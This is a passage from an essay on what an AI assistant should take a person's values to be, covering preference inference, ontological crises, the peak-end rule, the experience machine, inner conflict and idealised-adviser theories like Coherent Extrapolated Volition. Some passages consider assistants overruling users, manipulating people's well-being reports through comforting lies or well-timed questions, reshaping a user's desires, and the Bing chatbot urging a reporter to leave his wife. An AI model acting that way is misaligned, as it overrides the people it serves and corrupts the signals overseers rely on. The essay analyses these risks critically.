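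Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. From their play, the program inferred that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the player expected it to take the craft, then pressed whichever button would really take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often, by a significant margin, and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

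The players felt more in control when the program replaced their button presses, which is encouraging for building machines that allow for people's mistakes. But the study was small, and the players' mistakes were about the physics of a game, which the program described with at most seven numbers. Everyone also agreed on the goal and could see whether the craft had crashed. Ana's mistake, by contrast, is about what other people do when she isn't there, and she may never see the result.

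### When a concept refers to nothing

Ana is wrong about how kind home X is, but kindness does exist. Her father may want her to bury him facing the sea so that his wife's ghost can find him. Wentworth asks what a system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, given that ghosts probably don't exist. That person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an artificial agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, which would leave its goal undefined. He calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model of its environment.

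His solution is to translate each state s of the new model into states of the old one, and to apply the old utility function U to the result. If φ is the translation, the new utility function is U(φ(s)). A program finds φ by searching for translations in both directions that let each model match the other's predictions as accurately as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four squares, and then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the right-hand end of the new corridor to the right-hand end of the old one, and split the middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

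De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. The method also assumes that the two models are similar because both describe the same reality. That assumption holds for corridors and roughly for temperature. But a model of the world without ghosts has no state that corresponds to a contented ghost, so the method has nothing to translate that state into.

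A system could decide that the father's wish is empty because the ghost doesn't exist, and choose the cheapest grave. Or it could look for the nearest thing that does exist, such as his loyalty to his wife, which a grave facing the sea honours just as well. It could also simply do as he asked. The last two responses lead to the same grave here, but they would differ if he wanted to leave his savings to a medium who promised to pass on messages. Predictive accuracy can't settle which response is right, because that depends on what mattered to him about the ghost. He may be able to explain that if someone asks him while he is alive, though a firm believer in ghosts could reasonably find the question insulting.

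### Correcting people and overruling them

His likely reaction points to an objection to the whole approach. A system that tries to go by the facts has to rely on its own estimate of them, and it can classify any choice it disagrees with as a mistake. If Ana books home X and her assistant cancels the booking because it thinks she would want Y if she knew better, it has overruled her, even if it says it is serving her values. It may also be wrong. And because false beliefs can explain almost any choice, a designer who disapproves of what people choose can always find one to justify intervening.

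One reply is that an assistant can correct Ana's beliefs without making her decision for her. It can show her the bell records for X and let her choose again. A good doctor does much the same with a patient who has misunderstood an operation, and this fits Wright's view that a refusal counts because the decision belongs to the patient. This approach helps less when a system makes thousands of decisions that nobody has time to review, or when the evidence is too technical for her to judge, the cases that worry Lang and Forré. Choosing what to show her also gives the system a good deal of influence, as it did when the system chose which pictures of the world to show.

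Another reply limits which beliefs a system may correct. A reviewer of Wentworth's post points out that people's picture of the world changes as they learn. The reviewer proposes that the AI system start from the user's own prior, meaning how likely she finds various possibilities before seeing the evidence, so that relying on it is rational from her point of view. It could still do better than her because it would have more information and computing power. On this proposal, the assistant may act on the bell records because Ana would change her mind if she saw them, but it may not act on the fact that ghosts don't exist if her father would still believe in them after seeing the same evidence. This standard is more modest than asking what people would want if they were fully informed, but someone whose starting assumptions are bad enough will get an assistant that shares them.

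Neither reply makes it safe for the assistant to act without asking when there is time, partly because it can be wrong about Ana's concept as well as the facts. Suppose she reads the bell records and still chooses X because her father's oldest friend lives there. The assistant's score of 4 for X counted only kindness and comfort, and her choice is evidence that she also cares about something else.

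## Felt experience as the thing to track

Her father will have good and bad hours in whichever home Ana chooses, whatever she believed when she signed the contract. Her assistant could try to track how he feels during those hours, and treat choices and statements only as evidence of those feelings. This is attractive because pain seems bad for whoever has it, including someone who can no longer say what he wants. But an assistant can measure feelings while they last or ask about them afterwards, and the two results often differ.

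### Three kinds of utility

Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists later used the word for the weight an outcome carries in someone's decisions. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the modern notion decision utility and Bentham's experienced utility. They illustrate the difference with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

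Remembered utility is how good or bad an episode seems when someone looks back on it. The man with the toasters has none to rely on. Everyone else relies on it heavily, because people can learn from an experience only what they remember of it.

To show that someone chose the worse of two episodes, we need a way to score a whole episode. Kahneman and his co-authors start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, with zero for a neutral moment. They then propose three axioms for the total:

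- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time *t*, and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral moment. In other words, we rescale the moments and add them up. If the steps on the original scale are already equal, no rescaling is needed. The order of the moments makes no difference.

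The third axiom is the most open to dispute. A strenuous walk is more welcome after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis, so what comes before an experience does seem to matter. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the morning changes how the walk feels, and that instant utility already includes this change. Their answer explains the walk, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse, and no measurement of feelings could show that she is wrong.

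Adding up moments can also change what an assistant should do about Ana's evenings. If it considers only the evening, it will leave her to scroll, because she enjoys it. Suppose scrolling from eleven to one is worth 2 points a minute to her and sleep is worth 0, which puts scrolling ahead by 240 points. She gets up at seven either way and is awake for the next 960 minutes. If tiredness takes more than a quarter of a point off each of those minutes, going to bed at eleven has the higher total. She might not notice a difference that small, let alone report it.

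### Cold water and colonoscopies

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) looked for a case in which people would choose more pain over less. They had 32 male students each put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand spent 60 seconds in moderately painful 14°C water. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14°C and then 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about a degree. The warmer water still hurt, but most students found it distinctly less painful. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat.

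Of the 32 participants, 22 chose the long trial. Anyone who wanted to minimise pain would have chosen the short one, because the long trial contains all the pain of the short trial plus more.

The explanation that Kahneman and colleagues give is that people remember an episode by a few of its moments. The remembered pain is close to the average of the worst moment and the last one, which psychologists call the peak-end rule, and the length of the episode hardly counts, which they call duration neglect. Suppose the cold water causes pain of 8 and the slightly warmer water causes pain of 5:

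| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| First 60 seconds, at pain 8 | 480 | 480 |
| Next 30 seconds, at pain 5 | None | 150 |
| Total pain | 480 | 630 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6.5 |

The long trial has more total pain but leaves a better memory. Its total is higher under any rescaling that counts pain of 5 as bad at all, so the comparison doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

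The students' ratings fit the rule. For 21 of them, pain fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, and 17 of these chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only 5 of them chose it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 people who did not rate their pain during the trials, 24 chose the long trial.

Students also tended to say, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Most knew that it had lasted longer but did not use this knowledge, and one muttered that his choice didn't make much sense. Kahneman and his colleagues call the choice a mistake and doubt that the students would have kept a hand in the water after the first minute if the alternative had been a dry towel. People who compare descriptions of two such trials almost always pick the shorter one.

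In 1996, the physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman reported the same pattern in hospital patients. Their study included 154 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 who had their kidney stones broken up with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute. Their later ratings of the whole procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their peak and end pain, and 0.03 with the procedure's length, even though some colonoscopies took 4 minutes and others over an hour.

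Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients to test whether a gentler ending causes a better memory, which a correlation can't show. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This is uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurts less than what came before. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

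| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in memory is small but unlikely to be due to chance, whereas the difference in return rates easily could be. After adjusting for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the extension raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 96%. This is fairly weak evidence that a better ending changes what people do years later.

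Two details of the trial also complicate the peak-end rule. Average pain over the whole procedure correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.56) than either peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did alone. Patients in the extended group also had slightly less pain at the beginning and in the middle. These differences could be due to chance, but they may explain part of why those patients remembered the procedure more favorably.

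The rule has held up well since then, at least for short episodes. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a large peak-end effect under all the conditions they examined. It was stronger than the effects of an episode's length, beginning or trend. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, tested the rule on well-being in everyday life. The effect there depended on how they worded the question and whether they defined a "peak" or an "end" as a moment, a day or a week. It is less clear what counts as the end of a month in a care home than of a minute in cold water.

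### The experiencing self and the remembering self

Kahneman later described the conflict as one between two selves. An assistant would book the short trial to serve a student's experiencing self, but the long one to serve the remembering self.

The argument for the experiencing self is that the extra 30 seconds hurt, and a milder memory does not undo that. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes Kahneman as calling the confusion of experience with memory "a compelling cognitive illusion." Memory may also mislead people about how their lives are going. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction remember the intense highs and, because of duration neglect, give little weight to the long stretches of mild misery between them.

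People's forecasts are no more reliable. According to Kahneman and Sugden (2005), people underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. Ana might notice the garden at home X on her visit and imagine her father enjoying it every day, even though he will stop noticing it by the second month. Kahneman and Sugden therefore explore whether economists could judge policies by measured experience instead of stated preferences. One way to measure experience is the day reconstruction method, in which people recall the previous day episode by episode and report how each episode felt.

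One argument for the remembering self is that a colonoscopy takes half an hour, but the patient may remember it for years. If the memory keeps her from coming back, a doctor may miss a cancer, so an extra minute of discomfort that improves the memory could be well worth it. Someone who cares only about experience can agree, because dread, relief and illness are experiences too. The two views differ only when a memory has no further effects. Many people would probably pay much less for a wonderful holiday if they knew they would forget all of it. If they would still pay less when told that remembering it would bring them no further pleasure, they value the memory for its own sake.

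Neither self accounts for why a man can be right to sit up all night with his dying father. He feels wretched and may remember it as the worst night of his life. Kahneman and his co-authors leave room for such cases by saying that their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience the relevant standard. That judgement is easy for a colonoscopy, where the patient gains nothing from the pain itself. But they do not explain how to make it in general, so even a perfect record of Ana's feelings would not be enough for her assistant to determine when to go by them.

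### The experience machine

The best-known argument that experience is not all that matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would not know that you were in the tank, and you would not have to worry about abandoning anyone, because other people could plug in too. The argument runs as follows:

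1. If only experience matters to how well a life goes, the life that feels better from the inside is the better one for the person who lives it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than your life outside it.
3. So if only experience matters, you would be better off in the machine.
4. You would not be better off in the machine, as people's reluctance to plug in suggests.
5. Therefore, something besides experience matters.

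Nozick suggests that people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. He suggests they also want to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with a reality that nobody designed for them.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. People may refuse because they distrust the machine, or because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility in 2010 by asking students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation and that they could return to reality. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% preferred to stay in the simulation. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46% preferred to stay, and when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

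If people refuse Nozick's machine mainly because they want contact with reality, we would expect far more of these students to choose to leave. So attachment to the status quo probably explains a good part of the usual refusal. But it can't explain why about half the students would give up the only life they knew for one they had been told nothing about. Some may have hoped for a more pleasant life, while others seem to have wanted to live in the real world.

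Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, can also accept that people want contact with reality but deny that having it makes their lives go better. People who pursue real friendships and achievements usually end up happier than people who chase pleasure. So it would not be surprising if we learned to want these things for their own sake, and kept wanting them even in a thought experiment where they bring no extra happiness.

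This answer may save hedonism as a theory of welfare, but it doesn't help a system meant to serve people's preferences, because people like Ana want more than to believe that all is well.

### Values as feelings attached to concepts

Feelings could also be a useful guide to what people value, even if people value things other than feelings. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) develops this idea from the distinction in reinforcement learning between a state's reward and its value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. Catching the last train home is not very rewarding in itself, but it has a high value because being home is rewarding.

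An agent that learns in this way has to recognise which situations are alike in value, and Sotala suggests that concepts help people do this. On his account, human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and people then come to value those situations for their own sake. He proposes that the brain stores these values at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that goes with a concept.

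His evidence is suggestive. A DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games formed an internal representation of Space Invaders that placed screens with similar values close together, even if they looked quite different. Feelings seem to spread between related concepts in people too. Someone afraid of snakes may begin to dread the zoo, and then any situation in which a friend might suggest going there. Feelings also change with the body's needs. Rats usually dislike intensely salty tastes, but they like them when they are short of salt.

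Cravings are a problem for the theory. Sotala notes that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, so people can crave things they don't enjoy. He focuses on liking, because wanting without liking looks to him like a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. If Ana craved her phone but hardly enjoyed it, his value learner would discount the craving. She would probably be glad of that, but the result depends on a judgement about which process matters, and a brain scan could not settle that. The judgement is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

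In Sotala's sketch, the learner would identify what a person finds rewarding, from food to moral approval, and then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them. It would use this map to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about some future, it would estimate how rewarding she would find living in it, and therefore how much she would come to value it.

The last step looks dangerous, because a system could make any future rewarding by rewiring her brain. As a safeguard, Sotala would have the system evaluate its own actions with the same map. If the thought of a machine rewriting her mind repels her, the system is not allowed to do it. His account also differs from hedonism here. A person may feel warmly about honesty without wanting to be honest for the sake of that feeling, and on Sotala's account she values honesty itself.

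He acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order wishes, and a system would need such an explanation to make sense of Ana's evenings.

Gordon Worley, another AI safety researcher, made a bolder proposal in 2020. He defines values as the inputs to whatever process produces a person's decisions, and preferences as patterns we notice in those decisions afterwards. His best guess is that the inputs are valence, how good or bad something feels. If so, understanding values is partly a problem for neuroscience. One reader found it plausible that the brain uses valence as a single scale for rating most decisions, but did not accept that valence is what people mean by values. Even if the brain does use such a scale, that does not tell us which things people value.

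Rohin Shah questioned whether alignment needs a theory of values. He agreed with Worley that people are confused about what human values are, but said his friends are confused too, and he thought it would be broadly fine if AI systems were like his friends but superintelligent. Worley replied that friends seem safe because they have little power, and that a much more capable friend would do serious harm through misunderstandings that hardly matter now. Shah did not share this intuition. He added that he trusts his friends because of what he knows about how humans work in general, as well as how his friends behave.

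Worley's worry is strongest for a system that maximises a fixed description of someone's values, since any error in the description does more damage as the system gains power. Shah's comparison fits a system that asks when it is unsure and stops when someone objects. But Shah and his friends already have a great deal in common before they talk. Developers would have to give an AI system that common ground, or some substitute for it, without relying on shared biology.

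### Comparing one person's experience with another's

Suppose the care home has one quiet room, and both Ana's father and another resident, Mrs Silva, would like it. He says it would raise his days from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale, and she says it would raise hers from 5 to 8. If the home wants to give the room to whoever would benefit more, it has to know whether her three points represent a larger improvement than his two.

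The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle whether one person is more capable of happiness than another. He retold a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim but saw no scientific way to prove it false. He concluded that we treat people as equally capable of satisfaction on ethical grounds, not because science has shown that they are.

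The difficulty resembles the one with β in the Boltzmann model, where a strong preference and reliable choice have the same effect on behaviour. If Mrs Silva felt everything at half the intensity her numbers represent, she would still rank her days in the same order and make the same choices. But her gain would be 1.5, so the room should go to Ana's father.

John Harsanyi, also an economist, thought that people can make such comparisons by imagining themselves in other people's places. Ana would imagine living her father's life in the quiet room and in his present one, and then do the same for Mrs Silva. She has to take on their tastes and circumstances too. Ana might enjoy the street noise herself, but she has to imagine hearing it as a man of 84 who sleeps badly. Harsanyi assumed that people's reactions follow the same basic psychological laws, so that anyone with her father's body and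 history would feel what he feels. He granted that observation can't prove this, but he thought that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them.

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) gives a reason for caution about imagining other minds. Nagel holds that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and that we can understand what it is like only from the creature's own point of view or one similar enough. Someone who knows all about sonar can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and finding insects by their echoes, but she would learn only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel does think we can take up the point of view of another person who is sufficiently like us. Ana can probably imagine how the noise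 annoys her father now, but she may not be able to imagine his days at all if he develops severe dementia.

Kahneman and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. They point out that reported pleasure and pain rise with the strength of a stimulus, such as sugar or an electric shock, in much the same way for different people. People also share a recognisable neutral point, where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In one part of the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated the pain of 53 patients every minute. The average of the observer's peak and end estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings.

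This shows that people can read each other's pain reasonably well, and it makes the Brahmin's claim look unwarranted. It does not refute him, because doubling or halving everyone's hidden feelings would not change the correlation. The observer could judge only from faces, sounds and movements, so a patient who felt half as much pain but winced just as hard would have got the same score.

How far this matters depends on the comparison. If Ana's father uses the scale in the same way from one week to the next, his ratings can show whether he is happier after moving rooms. The trial with 682 patients did not require one person's 4 to mean the same as another's, because random assignment spreads different ways of using the scale roughly evenly over the two groups. Choosing between her father and Mrs Silva does require it. Assuming that they use the scale alike is reasonable for two people of similar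 age and background, and becomes less so the more they differ. (How to add up gains and losses across people is a further question, even when the units match.)

### Reported well-being as a training signal

Anyone who trains an AI system on its users' feelings has to decide when to ask about them. A rating at the end of a conversation measures remembered utility. If the peak-end rule applies, a chatbot that learns from such ratings could earn high ones by ending a frustrating forty-minute conversation with a good joke. Researchers can reduce this problem by prompting people at random moments during the day, as in experience sampling, though the prompts interrupt whatever people are doing. When only a later report is available, Kahneman and his co-authors suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers gives a total that accounts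 for the episode's length.

The period matters as well as the question. If the assistant asks Ana how she feels at midnight, it will miss her tiredness the next afternoon. Longer studies of chatbot users try to detect such delayed effects. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to talk to a chatbot by text or voice, and about different types of subject, for four weeks, and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The researchers used the answers to study how a chatbot affects well-being, not to train it.

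Training a system on the answers would create a further problem, because the system can raise people's reports without improving their lives. It could learn to ask when they are in a good mood, or persuade them that they are happier than they are. It could also make them feel better by means they would reject, such as comforting lies. It is therefore safer to use reports of well-being to check a system that pursues some other aim. If her father's ratings fall after a change in his care, somebody should find out why, and somebody should look at the bell records even if the ratings rise.

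## Conflict within one person and the appeal to an idealised self

Even a perfect record of what Ana chooses, says, believes and feels would show that she wants incompatible things at eleven o'clock at night. A common suggestion is to resolve the conflict by having her assistant go by what she would want if she were wiser and better informed. Whether this works depends partly on the kind of conflict.

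### One person as several parts

Alignment is a relation between an AI system and the person it serves. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, ask whether a person stands in this relation to herself. They think she usually doesn't, whichever definition of alignment we pick, and that most proposals ignore this. They illustrate the problem with a simple model of a person, which consists of

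- parts with different goals, which may or may not resemble agents
- a picture of the world that the parts share
- a process that turns what the parts want into actions, given that picture.

Suppose three parts of Ana's mind influence whether she keeps scrolling or goes to bed. One wants entertainment and another wants to avoid lying awake with her worries, and each favours scrolling by 1 point. The third wants her to be patient at breakfast and favours bed by 5 points. If her mind works like a majority vote, scrolling wins every evening by two to one, but if it added up the points, bed would win by 3.

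An assistant could take "what Ana wants" to mean the result of the process, and so keep the feed running. This neglects any part of her that regularly loses. It also gives a clever system a reason to interfere with her. Once it has learned how the parts and the process work, it can win her approval by changing them. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an assistant to make her more productive at work. Her friends, family, sport and art compete with work for her attention, so the assistant could succeed, at least for a while, by making her stop caring about them. It might do this even if it understood that she wouldn't want it, because it follows what she asked for.

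The assistant could instead serve the parts directly and replace her process with a better one. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, someone asks for help choosing a holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner debates and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone. It therefore books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel that will end the relationship. Even if the assistant is right about each of her parts, it has overridden her own way of deciding such questions, which had led her to plan a holiday with him.

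A more cautious assistant would make only Pareto improvements, changes that help some parts and harm none. It could offer Ana an audiobook in the dark, if that suited all three parts, but it could never choose between the phone and bed.

If the parts also disagree about the facts, bargaining will over time have to favour the part whose beliefs best predict what happens. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch that shows this for any policy that serves several players and cannot do better for one without doing worse for another, as judged by each player's own beliefs. In effect, the players bet their influence on their predictions. Suppose one part of Ana thinks there is a 90% chance she will feel awful after a late night, another thinks the chance is 50%, and they start with equal influence. After ten awful mornings, the pessimistic part has about 357 times as much influence as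 the other (1.8 to the tenth power). Kulveit and Hadshar find this somewhat cruel, because a part that forecasts badly may still want something worth having.

A third approach is to train a large model on everything about Ana, including her parts, her process and her beliefs, and then give that model more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar think this is what happens by default when developers ignore the problem. They expect the result to depend more on how the system scales than on what the person originally wanted, because some goals are easier to compute than others. A wish for more followers is simple to pursue on a larger scale, but it is hard to say what a wish to be a good daughter would become. Kulveit and Hadshar offer no proof of this judgement, but nobody has shown that the parts would keep their relative influence.

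Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, which the chatbot gave him. Without defending the chatbot, they argue that if designers don't specify how a system should handle a person's internal conflicts, almost any behaviour will be aligned with some part of that person.

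### Desires about desires

Ana seems able to break the tie herself, because she wishes her phone had less of a hold on her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that such second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, are central to being a person. He contrasted two drug addicts. One takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on. The other wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when he gives in, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. On this view, Ana's assistant should side with her wish about her phone.

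But a second-order desire is still a desire, and it can be borrowed, out of date or cruel. A man who grew up among people who condemned homosexuality may sincerely wish he did not love another man, and an assistant that helped him get rid of that love would probably do him great harm. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes Michael Smith's argument that anyone who bases reasons on desires alone has no grounds for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger. Frankfurt later said that what matters is whether a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly. That may exclude some borrowed wishes, but it doesn't help someone who is divided, which was the original problem. Armstrong would weight such wishes, but someone has to choose the weights.

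Kulveit and Hadshar add that appealing to such wishes only moves the conflict up a level, because a person's desires and her desires about them can settle into many stable combinations. Suppose Ana's pull towards bed has a weight of 51 and her pull towards her phone 49, and that each time she reflects, she wishes the stronger pull were stronger still, and one point shifts to it from the weaker. She will end up at 100 to 0 for bed, and approve of that. If she had started at 49 to 51, she would have ended up at 100 to 0 for the phone, and approved of that too. Which starting point the assistant finds could depend on whether it measures her desires on a Monday or a Saturday.

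In the discussion of their post, one reader who favours using these higher-order wishes accepted that there are many stable outcomes, but said that plenty of them are good and that we only need a process of reasoning we trust by our own standards. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a single right answer. But someone responded that the real danger is reaching a bad outcome because nobody understood the process they had set up, and the reader conceded the point.

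### What a better-informed self would advise

If Ana's present desires about her desires can't settle the matter, perhaps those of an improved Ana can. Philosophers developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces the steps from the simplest version to the modern one:

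| What is good for a person | Why it needs improving |
|---|---|
| What she wants | She may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects |
| What she would want if she had full information about it | She may not understand the information, or know what the alternatives are like |
| What she would want if she also understood it, had experienced every life open to her, and chose sensible means to her ends | She would now be a very different person. A labourer whose informed self has learned to love mathematics gains nothing from a difficult theorem |
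| What that informed self would want her to want, in her actual situation | Shemmer argues that the informed self still needs standards for giving advice |

Peter Railton set out the last version in 1986. Richard Brandt had earlier proposed cognitive psychotherapy, a procedure in which a person repeatedly confronts her desires with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. The desires that survive are the ones to follow. Philosophers often call theories of this kind ideal-adviser theories, although Brandt's is meant only to establish what the person herself would want after the treatment.

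Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed something similar as the goal of a superintelligent AI system. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. To find a person's volition in harder cases, the system would predict what the person would want if several things were different:

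- **He knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **He thought faster.** Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way if he had another week to think. Yudkowsky includes thinking better as well as faster.
- **He were more the person he wished he were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
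- **He had grown up further with other people.** The system should imagine people who argue with and influence each other, because someone reflecting alone in a padded cell would develop quite differently.

The system would also leave out any desire Fred would not want counted. It would then act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree, hence the "coherent" in the name. Combining many people's wishes raises its own problems. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wish were for a different system, or for none, the first should replace itself or shut down.

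Yudkowsky names three signs of trouble in an extrapolation of a person's wishes. Spread means that it could come out in several ways. Muddle means that the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky proposed that a distant self should have more power to forbid than to command. If our far-future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason not to destroy it all, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. Before he published the essay, he came to see such rules as suggestions for a pleasant world more than as part of the starting design.

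Applied to one person, the reasoning behind all these proposals is roughly this:

1. Ana's present wants conflict, and some of them rest on ignorance, haste or poor reasoning.
2. There could be a version of Ana without these faults.
3. That version would reach a settled view about what Ana should do in her actual situation.
4. Her view has authority for Ana, because it is what Ana would think if she weren't making mistakes.
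5. Therefore, a system that acts for Ana should do what that version would advise.

Hardly anyone disputes that Ana's wants conflict. The other premises are all open to challenge.

### Could anyone know that much?

The adviser has to know what each possible life would be like. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices like the one between a religious life and a secular one, where each life would turn you into a different person who came to value different things. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts this with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, since eating liquorice doesn't give you new tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and one of determined insensitivity is choosing which of her own capacities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so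 changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

David Sobel had made a similar argument in 1994. According to *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of it, he considers advisers who would live through the possible lives themselves. An adviser who remembers her earlier lives can't live the next one as Ana would. A woman who remembers forty years in a convent, for example, will not experience a career in business as someone without those memories would. If the adviser forgets each life before starting another, her judgements at different times may contradict each other, and we need some further way to choose between them. Murphy (1999) quotes another of Sobel's worries, that the limits idealisation removes play a basic part in our ability to value things at all. A long marriage, for example, may mean so much to people partly because they have only one life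 to spend on it.

Defenders have several replies, some of them listed in the same outline. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as we do with ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could judge a life accurately without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Norlin replies, most usefully, that Rosati's argument applies only to an adviser who knows everything about Ana's options. We could instead ask what Ana would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing.

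That is enough for her evenings, because she can try a month of early nights and a month of late ones and remember both reasonably well. It helps much less with a religious conversion, or with the lives a very powerful AI system might offer, which nobody has lived.

### Would her advice have authority?

Even if the adviser exists, Ana can still ask why she should care what this person wants. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind all such theories is that the standards for judging someone's life must not be alien to her own ends. Rosati argues that a fully informed adviser can fail this test. In Norlin's summary, an adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, but if the woman herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to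 order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

Railton's version tries to avoid this by asking what the adviser wants for Ana, not for herself. Shemmer replies that nothing guarantees that the adviser wants what is good for Ana. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion that the facts permit but don't require, and who wants his actual self to convert too. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent towards Ana means wanting her life to go well, and the adviser was supposed to tell us what that consists in.

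Brandt's procedure has the same problem. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt thinks the professor should ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy, and that the answer settles what he should want and choose. But the professor could agree that the treatment would make him prefer Los Angeles and still wonder whether that matters. The treatment relies on vivid repetition, as advertising does, so a change in his desires might show only that he is suggestible.

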